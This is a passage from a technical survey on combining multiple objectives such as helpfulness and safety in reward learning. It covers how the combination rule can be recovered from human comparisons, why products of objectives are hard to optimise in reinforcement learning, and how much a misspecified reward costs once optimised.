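| Noiseless comparisons of clips of any length | Rewards for impossible steps; multiplication by a positive constant; in some environments, any increasing transformation that keeps zero at zero |
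| Noiseless comparisons of complete runs | Everything invisible in noisy comparisons of complete runs; multiplication by a positive constant; possibly more |
| Comparisons of lotteries over complete runs | Everything invisible in noisy comparisons of complete runs; multiplication by a positive constant |

The noisy comparisons in the table follow the Bradley–Terry pattern with a known noise level. The first row is compatible with Knox and colleagues' second case because the two results allow different questions. Skalse and colleagues let a person compare clips of different lengths, including an empty clip, which has a reward of zero by definition. This fixes the constant that comparisons of equal-length clips leave open. Chatbots have no equally good reference point, since a blank reply may be a natural zero for helpfulness but would score close to the best possible for safety.

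When every run lasts one step, noiseless comparisons come out the same for a reward and any increasing transformation of it, such as the product and its square root. This matters when outcomes are uncertain. Skalse and colleagues point out that noiseless comparisons may then not contain enough information to find the best policy. The other kinds of data in the table do contain enough for the environment in which people made the comparisons.

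They also prove that combining two kinds of data leaves less ambiguity than either alone if each reveals something the other does not. A developer could therefore reduce the ambiguity by adding a few gambles or separate judgements of safety to a large set of ordinary comparisons. Adding more ordinary comparisons would not have the same effect. Even the most informative row of the table, though, concerns only the combined reward and doesn't determine how to split it into helpfulness and safety.

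### What choice frequencies can add

Noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones in the table because, under Bradley–Terry noise, the log-odds of a choice equal the gap in scores. Exact choice frequencies therefore reveal the spacing of the scores as well as their order. For example, labellers should choose C over A 67% of the time if the score is the logarithm of the product, and far more often if it is the raw product. Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise do not reveal spacing in this way.

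Choice frequencies are also consistent with more than one account of how people think. A person might multiply the scores and choose each response with a probability proportional to its product, which gives C a chance of 18/(18 + 9), or 67%. Adding the logarithms of the scores with Bradley–Terry noise predicts the same probabilities for every pair. The reward is the same in both accounts, so the difference matters more to psychologists than to a developer.

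A wrong noise model can be more harmful. Suppose that a labeller adds the scores with equal weights but makes more mistakes on difficult trade-offs, as in Shubatt and Yang's model of comparison complexity. With their simulation settings, this labeller chooses A over C 55% of the time and C over B 59% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these rates imply score gaps of 0.21 and 0.37, so a developer would solve

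3w₁ − 2w₂ = 0.21 and 2w₁ − w₂ = 0.37.

The fitted weights are about 0.53 for helpfulness and 0.69 for safety, so safety appears to be worth 30% more, although the labeller values them equally. A third comparison, between A and B, could expose the error, because the weights predict that A wins 64% of the time and the true rate is 57%. But the developer would need a couple of hundred answers to that pair to notice the difference, and a flexible model might fit it as a curve or an interaction.

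### Predicting choices without finding the weights

High accuracy on new comparisons is the usual test of a reward model. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, prove that a model can pass it without recovering the trade-off. They study weighted sums of m known features, with non-negative weights that add up to one. If answers are free of errors, a number of comparisons proportional to

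(m + log(1/δ)) / ε

is enough to predict all but a fraction ε of new answers correctly, with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds for any distribution of pairs, provided that the new pairs come from the same one.

The weights may still be impossible to find. If one response in each pair is better on every objective, such as C = (6, 3) against (5, 2), every set of weights predicts the same answers. The model is then perfectly accurate, even though the answers contain no information about the exchange rate between helpfulness and safety. Real datasets are less extreme, but they get closer to this case when they pair good responses with bad ones. The problem appears once a policy produces two good responses with opposite strengths, because their ranking depends on the weights.

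Bradley–Terry noise can make the weights recoverable, because how often people choose C over (5, 2) depends on the difference in reward. Ge and colleagues extend an earlier result that maximum likelihood then recovers the weights efficiently if the differences between responses vary enough in every direction. Without such a condition, noise can make even prediction hard. If most pairs are almost tied, people's answers are close to coin flips, and finding the better response takes a very large sample.

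If people answer without error, choosing the questions makes it possible to recover the weights to any desired accuracy. Ge and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly halves the range of possible weights, much like Shi and Knox's procedure, and finds them to within ε after roughly m · log(√m/ε) questions. With two objectives and ε = 0.1, three questions are enough. If people make errors, the algorithm asks each question many times and takes the majority answer. The number of repeats in their bound grows with 1/(p − ½)², where p is the chance of a correct answer when the weights are only just outside the permitted error. For the same two objectives with standard Bradley–Terry noise, p is about 0.525 and this factor is about 1,600. Well-chosen questions can therefore guarantee that the weights are recoverable, but noisy answers can still require many repeats.

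These results also cover some non-linear rules, because a feature can be any known function of the scores. A developer could use x, y and xy as features and read the interaction from the weight on xy. The developer would still have to choose the features in advance.

### Fitting flexible curves

Gaussian process methods estimate utility without assuming a formula for it. They start with a probability distribution over possible functions, typically one that favours smooth functions, and update it after each answer. The updated distribution gives an estimate of each option's utility and a measure of that estimate's uncertainty, which helps to choose the next question.

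*Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) uses two ways to add the assumption that more of each objective is better. The first uses an equal-weight sum as a starting point and drops it after five questions. The second adds imaginary comparisons in which every option loses to one with the best score on each objective and beats one with the worst score on each. In simulations with five objectives, both methods helped, and combining them worked best. Keeping the linear starting point throughout eventually did worse than never using it.

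Zintgraf and colleagues also found that asking simulated users to rank a growing list of options led to better choices than asking for one comparison at a time. The advantage was much less clear with people. Fifty online participants chose between job offers according to a written description of someone's preferences, with one minute for each type of question. In that minute, they answered about 15 pairwise questions or eight to ten ranking questions, and both methods led to similarly good jobs. Participants most often said they would prefer ranking in a decision-making tool.

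In a test with the city of Amsterdam, two traffic experts used the system to choose among 75 signal settings with 11 objectives, such as delays and queue lengths in different directions. They stopped after 22 and 20 questions when comparing pairs, and after 8 and 12 when ranking options. The two experts chose the same setting as each other when ranking, but different settings when comparing pairs. This is encouraging evidence that a few dozen questions can find an acceptable option in a limited set, but much weaker evidence about how the experts combined the objectives, since nobody knew their true utilities. The simulated users had a curved utility for each objective, but their total utility was always the sum of these, so the simulations did not test interactions between objectives.

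Dewancker, McCourt and Ainsworth (2016), in *Interactive Preference Learning of Utility Functions for Multi-Objective Optimization*, instead model utility as a product of rising curves, one per objective, each with two shape parameters. They simulated people with known utilities and asked them ten questions per objective. They then compared the learned and true rankings of 10,000 random options using rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect match.

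| True utility | Objectives | Questions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, weights 1 and 2 | 2 | 20 | 0.85–0.88 |
| Harmonic mean | 2 | 20 | 0.88–0.90 |
| One objective, subject to a threshold on another | 2 | 20 | 0.65–0.69 |
| One objective, subject to thresholds on two others | 3 | 30 | 0.29–0.33 |
| Harmonic mean of two, subject to a strict threshold on a third | 3 | 30 | 0.21–0.26 |

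The ranges cover three ways of choosing the questions, and random questions did nearly as well as carefully chosen ones. A product of free curves can rank options exactly as a sum does, for the same reason that a sum of free curves can match a product, so the good result for a weighted sum does not mean that the method detected addition.

The results for thresholds are poor partly because thresholds produce many ties. In the last row, an option is acceptable only if its third score is above 0.95. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 90% of random pairs contain two unacceptable options, which the simulated person calls equal. Most answers therefore give almost no information about the trade-off among acceptable options. The ties also lower the rank correlation used to measure success. Under the common tie-corrected version, a model that ordered every other pair correctly but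 never predicted a tie would score only about 0.31. Dewancker and colleagues show how hard thresholds are to learn from random pairs, but the low correlations exaggerate the model's errors.

### Fitting a worst-case rule

Knowing the form of the rule makes recovery much easier. Ozaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning*, assume a weighted version of the worst-case rule,

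U(x) = min(x₁/w₁, …, xₙ/wₙ),

and combine comparisons with "improvement requests". In an improvement request, a person looks at one option and names the objective that most needs to improve. Under this rule, the answer is the objective with the lowest value of xᵢ/wᵢ. If a person names safety at (6, 3) but helpfulness at (6, 5), their point of balance for a helpfulness score of 6 lies somewhere between safety scores of 3 and 5. Further requests can narrow the range.

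In simulations, the person followed the assumed rule with some noise, and each round had one comparison and one improvement request. Even with ten objectives, the average error in the weights fell to about 0.1 within a few tens of rounds. When Ozaki and colleagues used a smoother true utility and comparisons alone, the worst-case model did no better than a Gaussian process constrained to increase with every objective. They expect the Gaussian process to need more answers because it is more flexible.

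Improvement requests could also test whether a person adds raw scores. The weights in such a sum don't change with the scores, so the person should always name the same objective. Someone who names safety at (6, 3) and helpfulness at (3, 6) doesn't fit that pattern. The requests would still be identical whether the person multiplies scores or adds their logarithms.

### Choquet integrals

The Choquet integral is a family of rules that includes both weighted sums and the minimum. It gives a weight to every set of objectives as well as to each objective. For helpfulness x and safety y, it can be written as

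ax + by + (1 − a − b) · min(x, y),

where a and b lie between 0 and 1. The rule is a weighted sum if a + b = 1 and the minimum if both are zero. With a = b = 0.2, the responses (9, 1) and (1, 9) are each worth 2.6 and lose to (3, 3), which no weighted sum can reproduce.

Ordinary data may not reveal the interaction at all. A, B and C all have helpfulness scores at least as high as their safety scores, so min(x, y) is always y and the formula reduces to ax + (1 − a)y. A weighted sum therefore fits comparisons among such responses perfectly, whatever b is. To detect the interaction, the developer also needs responses whose safety scores are higher than their helpfulness scores.

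*Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) explains that n objectives require 2ⁿ − 2 weights, or 1,022 for ten objectives. Allowing interactions only between pairs of objectives reduces this to n + n(n − 1)/2, or 55 for ten.

Taking the minimum compares scores on different objectives directly, so helpfulness and safety must share a scale. In *Choquet integral in decision analysis*, Timonin (2016) criticises the usual practice of assuming a common scale and learning only the weights. The alternative is to also learn a curve for each objective. Timonin's analysis implies that the curves can be separated from the weights only if the objectives interact enough, even with unlimited data. If the rule changes where helpfulness and safety are equal, people's choices can reveal which levels count as equal. An additive rule has no such change,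 so the zero points of its curves remain arbitrary.

Comparisons also can't determine the scale when objectives trade off too little. *Axiomatization of the Choquet integral for 2-dimensional heterogeneous product sets* (2015) proves that, under the minimum or maximum rule, any increasing transformation of the curves fits equally well if it preserves which levels are equal across objectives. For example, the minimum of two positive scores ranks outcomes the same way as the minimum of their squares. With more objectives, some may interact while others don't. *Conjoint axiomatization of the Choquet integral for heterogeneous product sets* (2016) therefore divides the objectives into groups that don't interact with each other and states what the choices determine for each group.

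Keeney and Raiffa's more general utility functions raise a similar problem of size. Ha and Haddawy (1999), in *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models*, consider the version with one constant for every combination of objectives, which means 2ⁿ − 1 constants for n objectives. Once the curve for each objective is known, a comparison between outcomes or lotteries rules out all values of the constants on one side of a flat boundary. A person might have to answer an enormous number of questions to pin the constants down. The calculations also become difficult, with the worst-case running time of their exact method growing as m¹⁵ for five objectives and m constraints.

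A developer who only needs a good choice can stop asking questions before the answers identify the combination rule. *RIGA* (2023) describes an algorithm that keeps a set of candidate solutions, each of which is best or nearly best under some rule that fits the answers so far. For each candidate, it calculates the most the person could lose, under any of the remaining rules, by accepting it instead of another. It then asks the person to compare the candidate for which this loss is smallest with its strongest rival, and repeats the process until the loss is below a chosen limit.

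With S candidates and M rounds of search, the algorithm needs at most M · S² questions. This number is polynomial whenever S and M are, even for a Choquet integral with an exponential number of weights, though the calculations between questions may be slow. The guarantee holds only for candidates the search has generated, and only if the answers are consistent. The remaining rules could differ widely on a response outside that set.

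## Whether the best behaviour can be found

Even if a developer knows exactly how people combine their objectives, training still has to find a policy that scores well under that rule. This can be much harder when the objectives are multiplied than when they are added, because high products are rare and the usual method of planning several steps ahead stops working.

### How rare a high product is

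If each objective's score is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the average of the scores is above 0.5 half the time, however many objectives there are, but their product is above 0.5 much less often.

We can find out how often by taking logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Let yᵢ = −ln xᵢ. The chance that yᵢ exceeds a positive number y is the chance that xᵢ is below e^(−y), which is e^(−y). Waiting times between random events have the same distribution if the events occur once a minute on average. The product exceeds a threshold t when y₁ + … + yₙ is less than L = −ln t, which corresponds to at least n events in the first L minutes. The number of events follows a Poisson distribution, so

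P(x₁ · … · xₙ > t) = 1 − t · (1 + L + L²/2! + … + L^(n−1)/(n − 1)!).

For t = 0.5, L is about 0.693. With two objectives, the chance is 1 − 0.5 × 1.693, or 15%.

| Number of objectives | Product above 0.5, independent scores | Product above 0.5, all scores equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 15% | 29% |
| 3 | 3% | 21% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.08% | 13% |

### A future with many factors

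Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, applies this model to humanity's long-term future. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one, and argue that such futures are a narrow target because a single flaw can remove most of a future's value. One example is a world of happy, free people who are all clones of one another. They suggest treating value as a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. With five independent factors, the average value is 0.03, and three quarters of futures score below 0.034.

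Almost no future in this model reaches a perfect 1, so Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the 99.9th percentile, about 0.48, as the best feasible future. By the formula above, about 1.5% of futures reach half of that, compared with the 0.08% that exceed 0.5.

The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. If wise institutions tend to improve every factor at once, the scores rise together. In the extreme case where all the scores are equal, the share above 0.5 is 13%. If material abundance guarantees at least 0.8 on each of five independent factors, the share is about 86%.

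How rare valuable futures are also depends on the scale used to measure value. The geometric mean ranks futures exactly as the product does, but 27% of futures have a geometric mean above 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill set the scale using gambles. On their definition, a future is worth less than half as much as the best one if a coin flip between the best future and extinction would be better. They admit that this makes their conclusion less intuitive, since it implies preferring a gamble with a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction to many futures that sound wonderful.

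Another of their arguments doesn't rely on multiplication. If value grows in proportion to the resources used well, a flourishing civilisation confined to the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of what is feasible. This argument depends on that view of value, and they accept that some other views, which they find less plausible, make great futures easy to reach.

An outcome that is rare among random draws can still be easy to find by searching. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that society might hit a narrow target if people converge on the right values or compromise well. The same is true of training. If we drew all five scores together at random, we would need about 1,300 attempts on average to get a product above 0.5. If we instead drew each score ten times separately and kept the best, 50 draws would give an average product of 0.62. Improving the scores separately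 works here because they are all positive, so raising any one of them raises the product. It works less well when objectives conflict, or when the agent can't tell which of them has improved.

### When improvements barely register

Many training methods improve a policy by following the slope of the reward. If the reward is the product xyz of three scores, its slope in x is yz, so the gain from improving one objective depends on the other two. When all three scores are 0.1, raising x to 0.2 increases the product by only 0.001. When the other two are 0.9, the same change increases it by 0.081. With five objectives at 0.1, the slope in each is 0.0001.

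Multiplying the reward by a large constant makes these differences bigger, but it also magnifies noise in the reward model. If two of the scores are exactly zero, rescaling can't help, because improving either one alone leaves the product at zero. The agent gets no signal until it happens to improve both at once.

Taking logarithms solves most of this problem. The slope of log x + log y + log z in x is 1/x whatever the other scores are, so it is 10 when x is 0.1. Taking logarithms also doesn't change which outcome is best when outcomes are certain.

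Training on the logarithm of the product can change which policy is best when outcomes are random. A policy whose product is 0.81 half the time and 0.01 otherwise has an average product of 0.41, so it beats one that always gets 0.25. But its average logarithm is −2.41, which is lower than the other policy's −1.39. A developer who wants the highest average product would therefore get the wrong policy from training on logarithms. This problem does not arise for a rule applied to average returns, because the developer takes the logarithm after averaging.

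Logarithms also fail at zero, where they go to minus infinity. A common fix is to add a small constant λ to each score first, but this moves the zero point. With λ = 1, scores of (0, 8) beat (2, 1.5), because 1 × 9 is more than 3 × 2.5, even though the original products are 0 and 3.

### Why step-by-step planning fails

Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids examining every possible run by using the Bellman equation. Without discounting, it is

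V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + E(V(s′))],

where V(s) is the best average return from state s, and s′ is the state that follows action a. The agent can work backwards from the end of the task, finding the best action in each state. This works because rewards add up. Whatever the agent has already earned increases the total of every continuation by the same amount, so it can't affect which continuation is best.

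When the objectives are multiplied together, past rewards do affect the choice. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) compares two continuations that earn (1, 1) and (10, 0). The first is better on its own, with a product of 1 against 0. But if the agent has already earned (0, 10), the totals are (1, 11) and (10, 10), and the second is better, with a product of 100 against 11.

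The agent can plan correctly if it keeps track of its accumulated rewards R and the number of steps left, t:

V(s, R, t) = max over a of E(V(s′, R + r(s, a), t − 1)), with V(s, R, 0) = f(R).

Peng and colleagues prove that a discounted version of this equation gives the best policy for the average of combined returns. Because R can take so many values, they round the totals to a grid. They show that this finds a nearly optimal policy in pseudopolynomial time if the rule is smooth and the number of objectives is fixed. Pseudopolynomial means that the running time is polynomial in the values of numbers such as the length of the run, rather than in the number of digits needed to write them. But the grid grows exponentially with the number of objectives. With 1,000 levels for each total, two objectives give a million combinations and five give 10¹⁵.

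An agent that ignores past rewards can do much worse than one that remembers them. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Fan and colleagues, describes a task with n users in which one user, chosen at random, first gets a point. The agent then chooses one user to leave out and gives everyone else a point. An agent that remembers who got the first point can leave that user out, so that everyone ends up with one point and the geometric mean is 1. An agent that sees only the current state has to guess, and its geometric mean is at most 1/n on average, or a tenth with ten users.

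*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) notes that an agent must still take its reward totals into account after training, whatever algorithm trained it. If the rewards are learned, the developer would have to keep the reward models running to score what the agent has done so far.

Developers often add small rewards for progress, and under certain conditions this doesn't change the best policy in an ordinary task. Vamplew and colleagues warn that it may change the best policy when a non-linear rule combines the rewards, and suggest treating the added reward as a separate objective.

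### Dividing indivisible goods

More clever planning can't remove the difficulty entirely. Fan and colleagues show this by turning a known hard problem into a reinforcement learning task. The problem is to divide m indivisible items among n users so that the geometric mean of their total values is as high as possible. The conversion is simple:

1. Each item is a state, and the agent visits the items in a fixed order.
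2. In each state, the agent has n actions, one for giving the item to each user.
3. Giving an item to a user adds that user's value for the item to the corresponding objective and nothing to the others.

Each run of this task divides up all the items, and its score is the geometric mean for that division. Any fast algorithm for finding good policies would therefore also find good divisions of the items quickly.

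A small case shows why the problem is difficult. Suppose two users both value five items at 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4. If the agent always gives the next item to whoever has less, one user ends up with 8 + 5 + 4 = 17 and the other with 7 + 6 = 13, for a product of 221. The best division gives one user 8 + 7 = 15 and the other 6 + 5 + 4 = 15, for a product of 225. To reach it, the agent must give the two most valuable items to the same user, which looks unfair until the last item is given out. There are only 32 ways to divide five items between two users, but about 10¹⁵ ways to divide 50.

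The division problem is APX-hard, which means that for some fixed factor above 1, guaranteeing a policy within that factor of the best is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best policy in every case. This holds even when the environment has no randomness and the developer can list all its states, a setting in which weighted sums are easy to optimise.

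The hardness result is compatible with the algorithm of Peng and colleagues because it allows the number of users, and so the number of objectives, to grow with the problem, whereas their guarantee assumes a fixed number. The result also does not imply that simple methods do badly on typical problems. In the example, the simple rule reached 99% of the best geometric mean.

### Welfare Q-learning

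Fan and colleagues also propose a practical algorithm, Welfare Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table that estimates the future return from every action in every state. Their version makes two changes:

1. Each entry is a list of future returns, one per objective. To update an entry, the algorithm looks at the next state and assumes that the agent will take the action whose list has the highest geometric mean.
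2. When it acts, the agent adds what it has already earned to each list and picks the action with the highest geometric mean for the total.

The second change lets the agent favour objectives that it has neglected. But the table doesn't account for past rewards, so the algorithm can miss the best policy. Fan and colleagues don't claim that it always finds the best one.

The claim that the table always converges rests on a proof that wrongly assumes an update brings any two tables closer together. Suppose one table lists returns of (10, 1) and (1, 10.01) for two actions. The second action is chosen because its returns have the higher product. If another table differs only in listing (10, 1.002) for the first action, the first action is chosen instead. A difference of 0.002 between the tables has then become a difference of about 9 in the returns passed back to the previous state. The algorithm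 may still converge in many tasks.

Fan and colleagues tested Welfare Q-learning on a simulated taxi that carried one passenger at a time on several routes, with each route as a separate objective. They also tested it on an agent that gathered gold, gems and swords. They compared the method with three alternatives: a weighted sum with the best weights they could find, a policy that switched between specialists at regular intervals, and their own table without memory of past rewards. They averaged the results over 50 runs.

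Welfare Q-learning had the highest geometric mean in both tasks. In the taxi task, the weighted sum had the highest total return but the lowest geometric mean, because no weights made the taxi serve every route. Switching between specialists came close to Welfare Q-learning in this task, since serving one route at a time is a good strategy. Switching did less well in the resource-gathering task, where each specialist walked past useful items of other kinds.

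Fan and colleagues then multiplied the reward for swords by 50. The weighted-sum agent, which had neglected swords, now gathered them and ignored gems, while the Welfare Q-learning agent kept roughly the same balance. These results show that a modest algorithm can beat weighted sums on a non-linear goal despite the hardness result. Fan and colleagues compared it only with other imperfect methods, though, so we can't tell how far it falls short of the best policy. Learning also slowed as they added objectives.

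### Why rules applied to averages are easier

Dividing indivisible goods becomes much easier if only average returns matter, because the agent can randomise. With the five items above, it can flip a coin for each one instead of searching for a perfect split. Both users then get 15 on average, and the product of the averages is 225, although a single run can still be very unequal.

The general argument describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Let d(s, a) be this frequency. The average return on objective i is

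Jᵢ = sum over s and a of d(s, a) · rᵢ(s, a),

which is linear in d. The limits on d are linear too, because the agent must leave each state as often as it enters it, apart from starts and ends. The possible frequencies therefore form a convex set. If the rule f is concave, the developer is looking for the highest point of a concave function on a convex set, where every local maximum is also a global one. Standard methods solve such problems efficiently when the states are few enough to list.

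This covers the geometric mean and the minimum. It also covers requiring a minimum level of average safety, which only adds another linear constraint. It doesn't cover a rule that counts how many thresholds the averages meet, because such a rule jumps at each threshold and is flat in between.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FairDICE*, extend this approach to offline learning, in which the agent has a fixed dataset and can't try new actions. Their method maximises

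u₁(J₁) + … + uₙ(Jₙ) − β · (distance from the dataset),

where each uᵢ is a concave curve, such as a logarithm. The distance measures how far the new policy's frequencies d are from those in the data, and β sets how strongly the method discourages such changes.

While solving this problem, FairDICE finds a weight for each objective. With logarithms, the weight is 1/Jᵢ, so an objective with a low return counts for more. Kim and colleagues give an example with two actions that earn (1, 4) and (3, 1). The best mixture takes the first action 58% of the time and earns (1.83, 2.75) on average. Its weights are 0.55 and 0.36, which give both actions a weighted sum of 2. A best policy under a smooth rule always has supporting weights, but other policies can tie with it under those weights. The distance penalty breaks the tie, so an ordinary weighted-sum method with the same weights and penalty finds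 the same policy as FairDICE. FairDICE's advantage is that it finds the weights in a single training run.

Kim and colleagues first tested this in a small maze with three goals, using 300 runs by an agent that moved at random. A policy trained on the sum of the returns favoured the nearest goal. FairDICE with logarithms earned about 5% less total return but spread its visits almost evenly among the goals. In five simulated robot tasks with two objectives each, it matched or beat the best result from three existing methods, each tested with 30 sets of weights. The method needs strictly concave rules, and its performance depends on β and on the quality of the data.

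### Combining both kinds of average

Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, cover rules applied within runs as well. Their goal has the form

G(E(F(R))),

where F transforms the total rewards R of each run and G combines the averages of the results. If F does nothing, the rule applies only to averages. If G just adds, the method optimises the average of combined returns.

AETDICE adds the running totals to the state and rewards the agent for each change in F, as described earlier for a single score. The average of F is then linear in how often the agent visits each of these larger states, so the problem is concave whenever G is, whatever shape F has. This is consistent with the hardness result because the concave problem has an unknown for every combination of state, totals and action, and in the task of dividing goods the number of combinations can grow exponentially. An offline method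 also needs a dataset that covers enough of the possible totals.

In a simulated taxi task with two groups of passengers, a policy that applied the rule to each run served both groups every time, while one that applied it to averages across runs served only one group per run, and which group varied. Kim and colleagues could also set a balance between the two.

A test with a walking robot shows why several reward terms can be useful. When rewarded for forward progress relative to effort, the robot learned to crouch to save energy, and it fell in 21.3% of runs. Adding a term that dropped steeply as the robot spent less time upright reduced falls to 1.7% of runs. The two terms were logarithms added together, so the combined reward worked like a product within each run.

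This framework partly meets the need for several timescales that Mertens and colleagues identified in their toxic-exposure example. F can handle the monthly totals, and an extra reward can record the harm from each day's dose. But their S-shaped harm curve is not concave, so applying it to long-term averages would lose the guarantee that any local maximum is also the global maximum.

### How many samples it takes

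Until recently, non-linear rules seemed to need far more data than ordinary rewards, even when applied to averages. In *Joint Optimization of Concave Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Agarwal and Aggarwal proved that a gradient-based method gets within ε of the best value after a number of runs proportional to 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary reinforcement learning. Ignoring other factors, an error of 0.01 would take 100 million runs instead of 10,000.

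Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trace the gap to a bias in estimating the slope. With logarithms, the slope depends on 1/J, and the algorithm has to estimate the average return J from a sample. Suppose J is 2 and the estimate is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The estimate is right on average, but the average of 1/1 and 1/3 is about 0.67, while the true 1/J is 0.5, so the algorithm tends to give the objective too much weight. Earlier methods used large batches of runs at every step to keep this bias small.

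Ganesh and Aggarwal reduce the bias with fewer runs by varying the batch size at random. Most batches are small, but the algorithm occasionally uses a large one to measure how much the estimate changes when the number of runs doubles. It gives that correction extra weight to make up for its rarity. On average, the result has the same bias as an estimate from a very large batch. The total number of runs falls to the order of 1/ε², the best possible rate for ordinary rewards. If the rule is smooth enough, most of the bias cancels and a simpler algorithm achieves the same rate. For logarithms and similar curves, every average return must stay above some positive level, because the slope changes too abruptly near zero.

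*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) extends such guarantees to environments with too many states to list, provided that known features describe how the environment changes. Its algorithms explore by giving extra credit to actions with uncertain results. One version that reuses old data also needs on the order of 1/ε² runs, apart from an error that depends on the kind of policy.

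Lin and colleagues' result does not yet cover the product of average returns. It requires a goal that adds up a separate value for each time step, and it assumes that the goal's slope for each state and action depends on only a few of the visit frequencies. These conditions suit goals such as imitating an expert or exploring widely. The product cannot be split up by time step, because the value of more safety at one step depends on helpfulness at every other step.

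### Worst cases and ordinary training

Much of this difficulty disappears for a chatbot that gives a single response, because it has no later steps to plan. Developers can still face weak gradients, but the drug-design experiments by Gao and colleagues show that training on a non-linear reward can work well.

The hardness result is more relevant to agents that work through many steps and must balance objectives within each run, but it describes the worst case over all environments, with no limit on the number of objectives. A developer with two or three objectives can track the running total for each, and usually needs a good policy more than a provably best one. Training a large neural network isn't guaranteed to find the best policy for a weighted sum either, so in practice it is more useful to compare how much worse training does when the rule is non-linear. The evidence so far comes mostly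 from small simulations, in which methods designed for non-linear rules usually beat weighted sums at the non-linear goal.

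## What a wrongly recovered reward costs once it is optimised

Training moves a policy towards whatever the learned reward scores highly, so the harm from an error depends on which policy it produces. Regret measures this harm as the true value of the best policy minus the true value of the policy that training produced. A learned reward can be wrong in many ways and still cause no regret, because some errors leave the best policy unchanged.

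Some errors in a recovered reward are harmless. Adding ten points to every response to one prompt changes no choice between those responses. Potential shaping, which comparisons of complete runs cannot detect, is also harmless. Doubling every score keeps the best response the same, but if training penalises distance from the reference model, it has the same effect as halving the penalty's weight τ, so the policy moves further from that model. An error can also be harmless in one environment and harmful in another. Equal weights, for example, found the best policy under one limit on the agent's returns and a worthless one under another.

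### Leaving out an objective

Suppose an agent has 12 units of effort to divide among helpfulness, safety and honesty, and each unit raises one score by a point. It currently scores 2 on each and has 6 units unused. The labellers never compared responses that differed in honesty, so the learned reward omits it. If this reward has diminishing returns in the other two objectives, training leads to scores of (6, 6, 0) instead of (4, 4, 4). The harm depends on how people actually combine the three scores.

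| True value | Start (2, 2, 2) | After training (6, 6, 0) | Balanced (4, 4, 4) | Loss against the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6 | 12 | 12 | none |
| Sum of square roots | 4.24 | 4.90 | 6 | 18% |
| Product | 8 | 0 | 64 | 100% |

Under the sum, extra helpfulness and safety fully make up for the missing honesty. Under the sum of square roots, they make up for most of it, and the agent still does better than before training. Under the product, training reduces the agent's value to zero.

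If honesty can't fall below 1, the agent ends at (5.5, 5.5, 1). The product is then 53% below its best value, but the geometric mean is only 22% below its best, even though the two measures rank outcomes identically. Percentage losses are therefore informative only if the scale reflects how people judge gambles.

### Getting the weights wrong

When objectives are multiplied together, getting their weights wrong can do much less harm than leaving one out. Suppose two objectives, x and y, share a budget of 10 units, and the true value is √(xy), which is highest at (5, 5). If the developer recovers a product with the wrong weights, x^0.7 · y^0.3, the best split under that rule gives each objective a share of the budget equal to its weight, which is (7, 3). The true value of that split is √21, or about 4.58 instead of 5, a loss of about 8%.

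If the learned weight on x is w, the agent achieves a fraction 2√(w(1 − w)) of the best value. This is 98% for a weight of 0.6, 80% for 0.8 and 60% for 0.9. Small errors in w reduce the value only slightly because the true value is almost flat near its peak.

In a weighted sum, the same weights would lead to choosing (10, 0), where 0.7x + 0.3y is highest but the true reward is zero. Weights of 0.51 and 0.49 would lead to the same choice. Here the form of the learned rule matters far more than the accuracy of its weights.

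Omitting an objective is the same as giving it a weight of zero, and even a small weight avoids most of the loss if the learned rule multiplies the scores. In the 12-unit example, weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 lead to scores of 5.4, 5.4 and 1.2, whose geometric mean is 3.27, or 82% of the best possible.

An agent that multiplies scores when people actually add them spreads its effort evenly when it should sometimes specialise, but with k objectives and a fixed budget it still achieves at least 1/k of the best weighted sum. An agent that adds scores when people actually multiply them can lose all of the achievable value. A developer who can't tell which rule people use therefore has some reason to err towards multiplication, provided the scores have a meaningful zero.

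### When optimisation is worse than doing nothing

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general model of an agent whose reward includes only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. Resources are limited, and increasing any attribute uses more of them. If optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the agent could reduce it, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the reward includes, and score higher.

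They illustrate this with a recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four scores, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If scores can't be negative, the best state scores 5 on each attribute, for a total of 20. A system that starts at (3, 3, 6, 6) has a total of 18. If it optimises only revenue and engagement, it ends near (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), with a total of 14.1. So leaving out attributes can reduce true value even when true value is a simple sum, because each further point on an attribute takes more resources than the last.

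Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition for the loss to be unlimited, which is that for every level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact. Here, compact means that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worth less than u. If the condition holds, optimising any fixed incomplete reward eventually pushes true value below any chosen level, provided that the omitted attributes can fall far enough. If it doesn't hold, there is some incomplete reward for which this doesn't happen.

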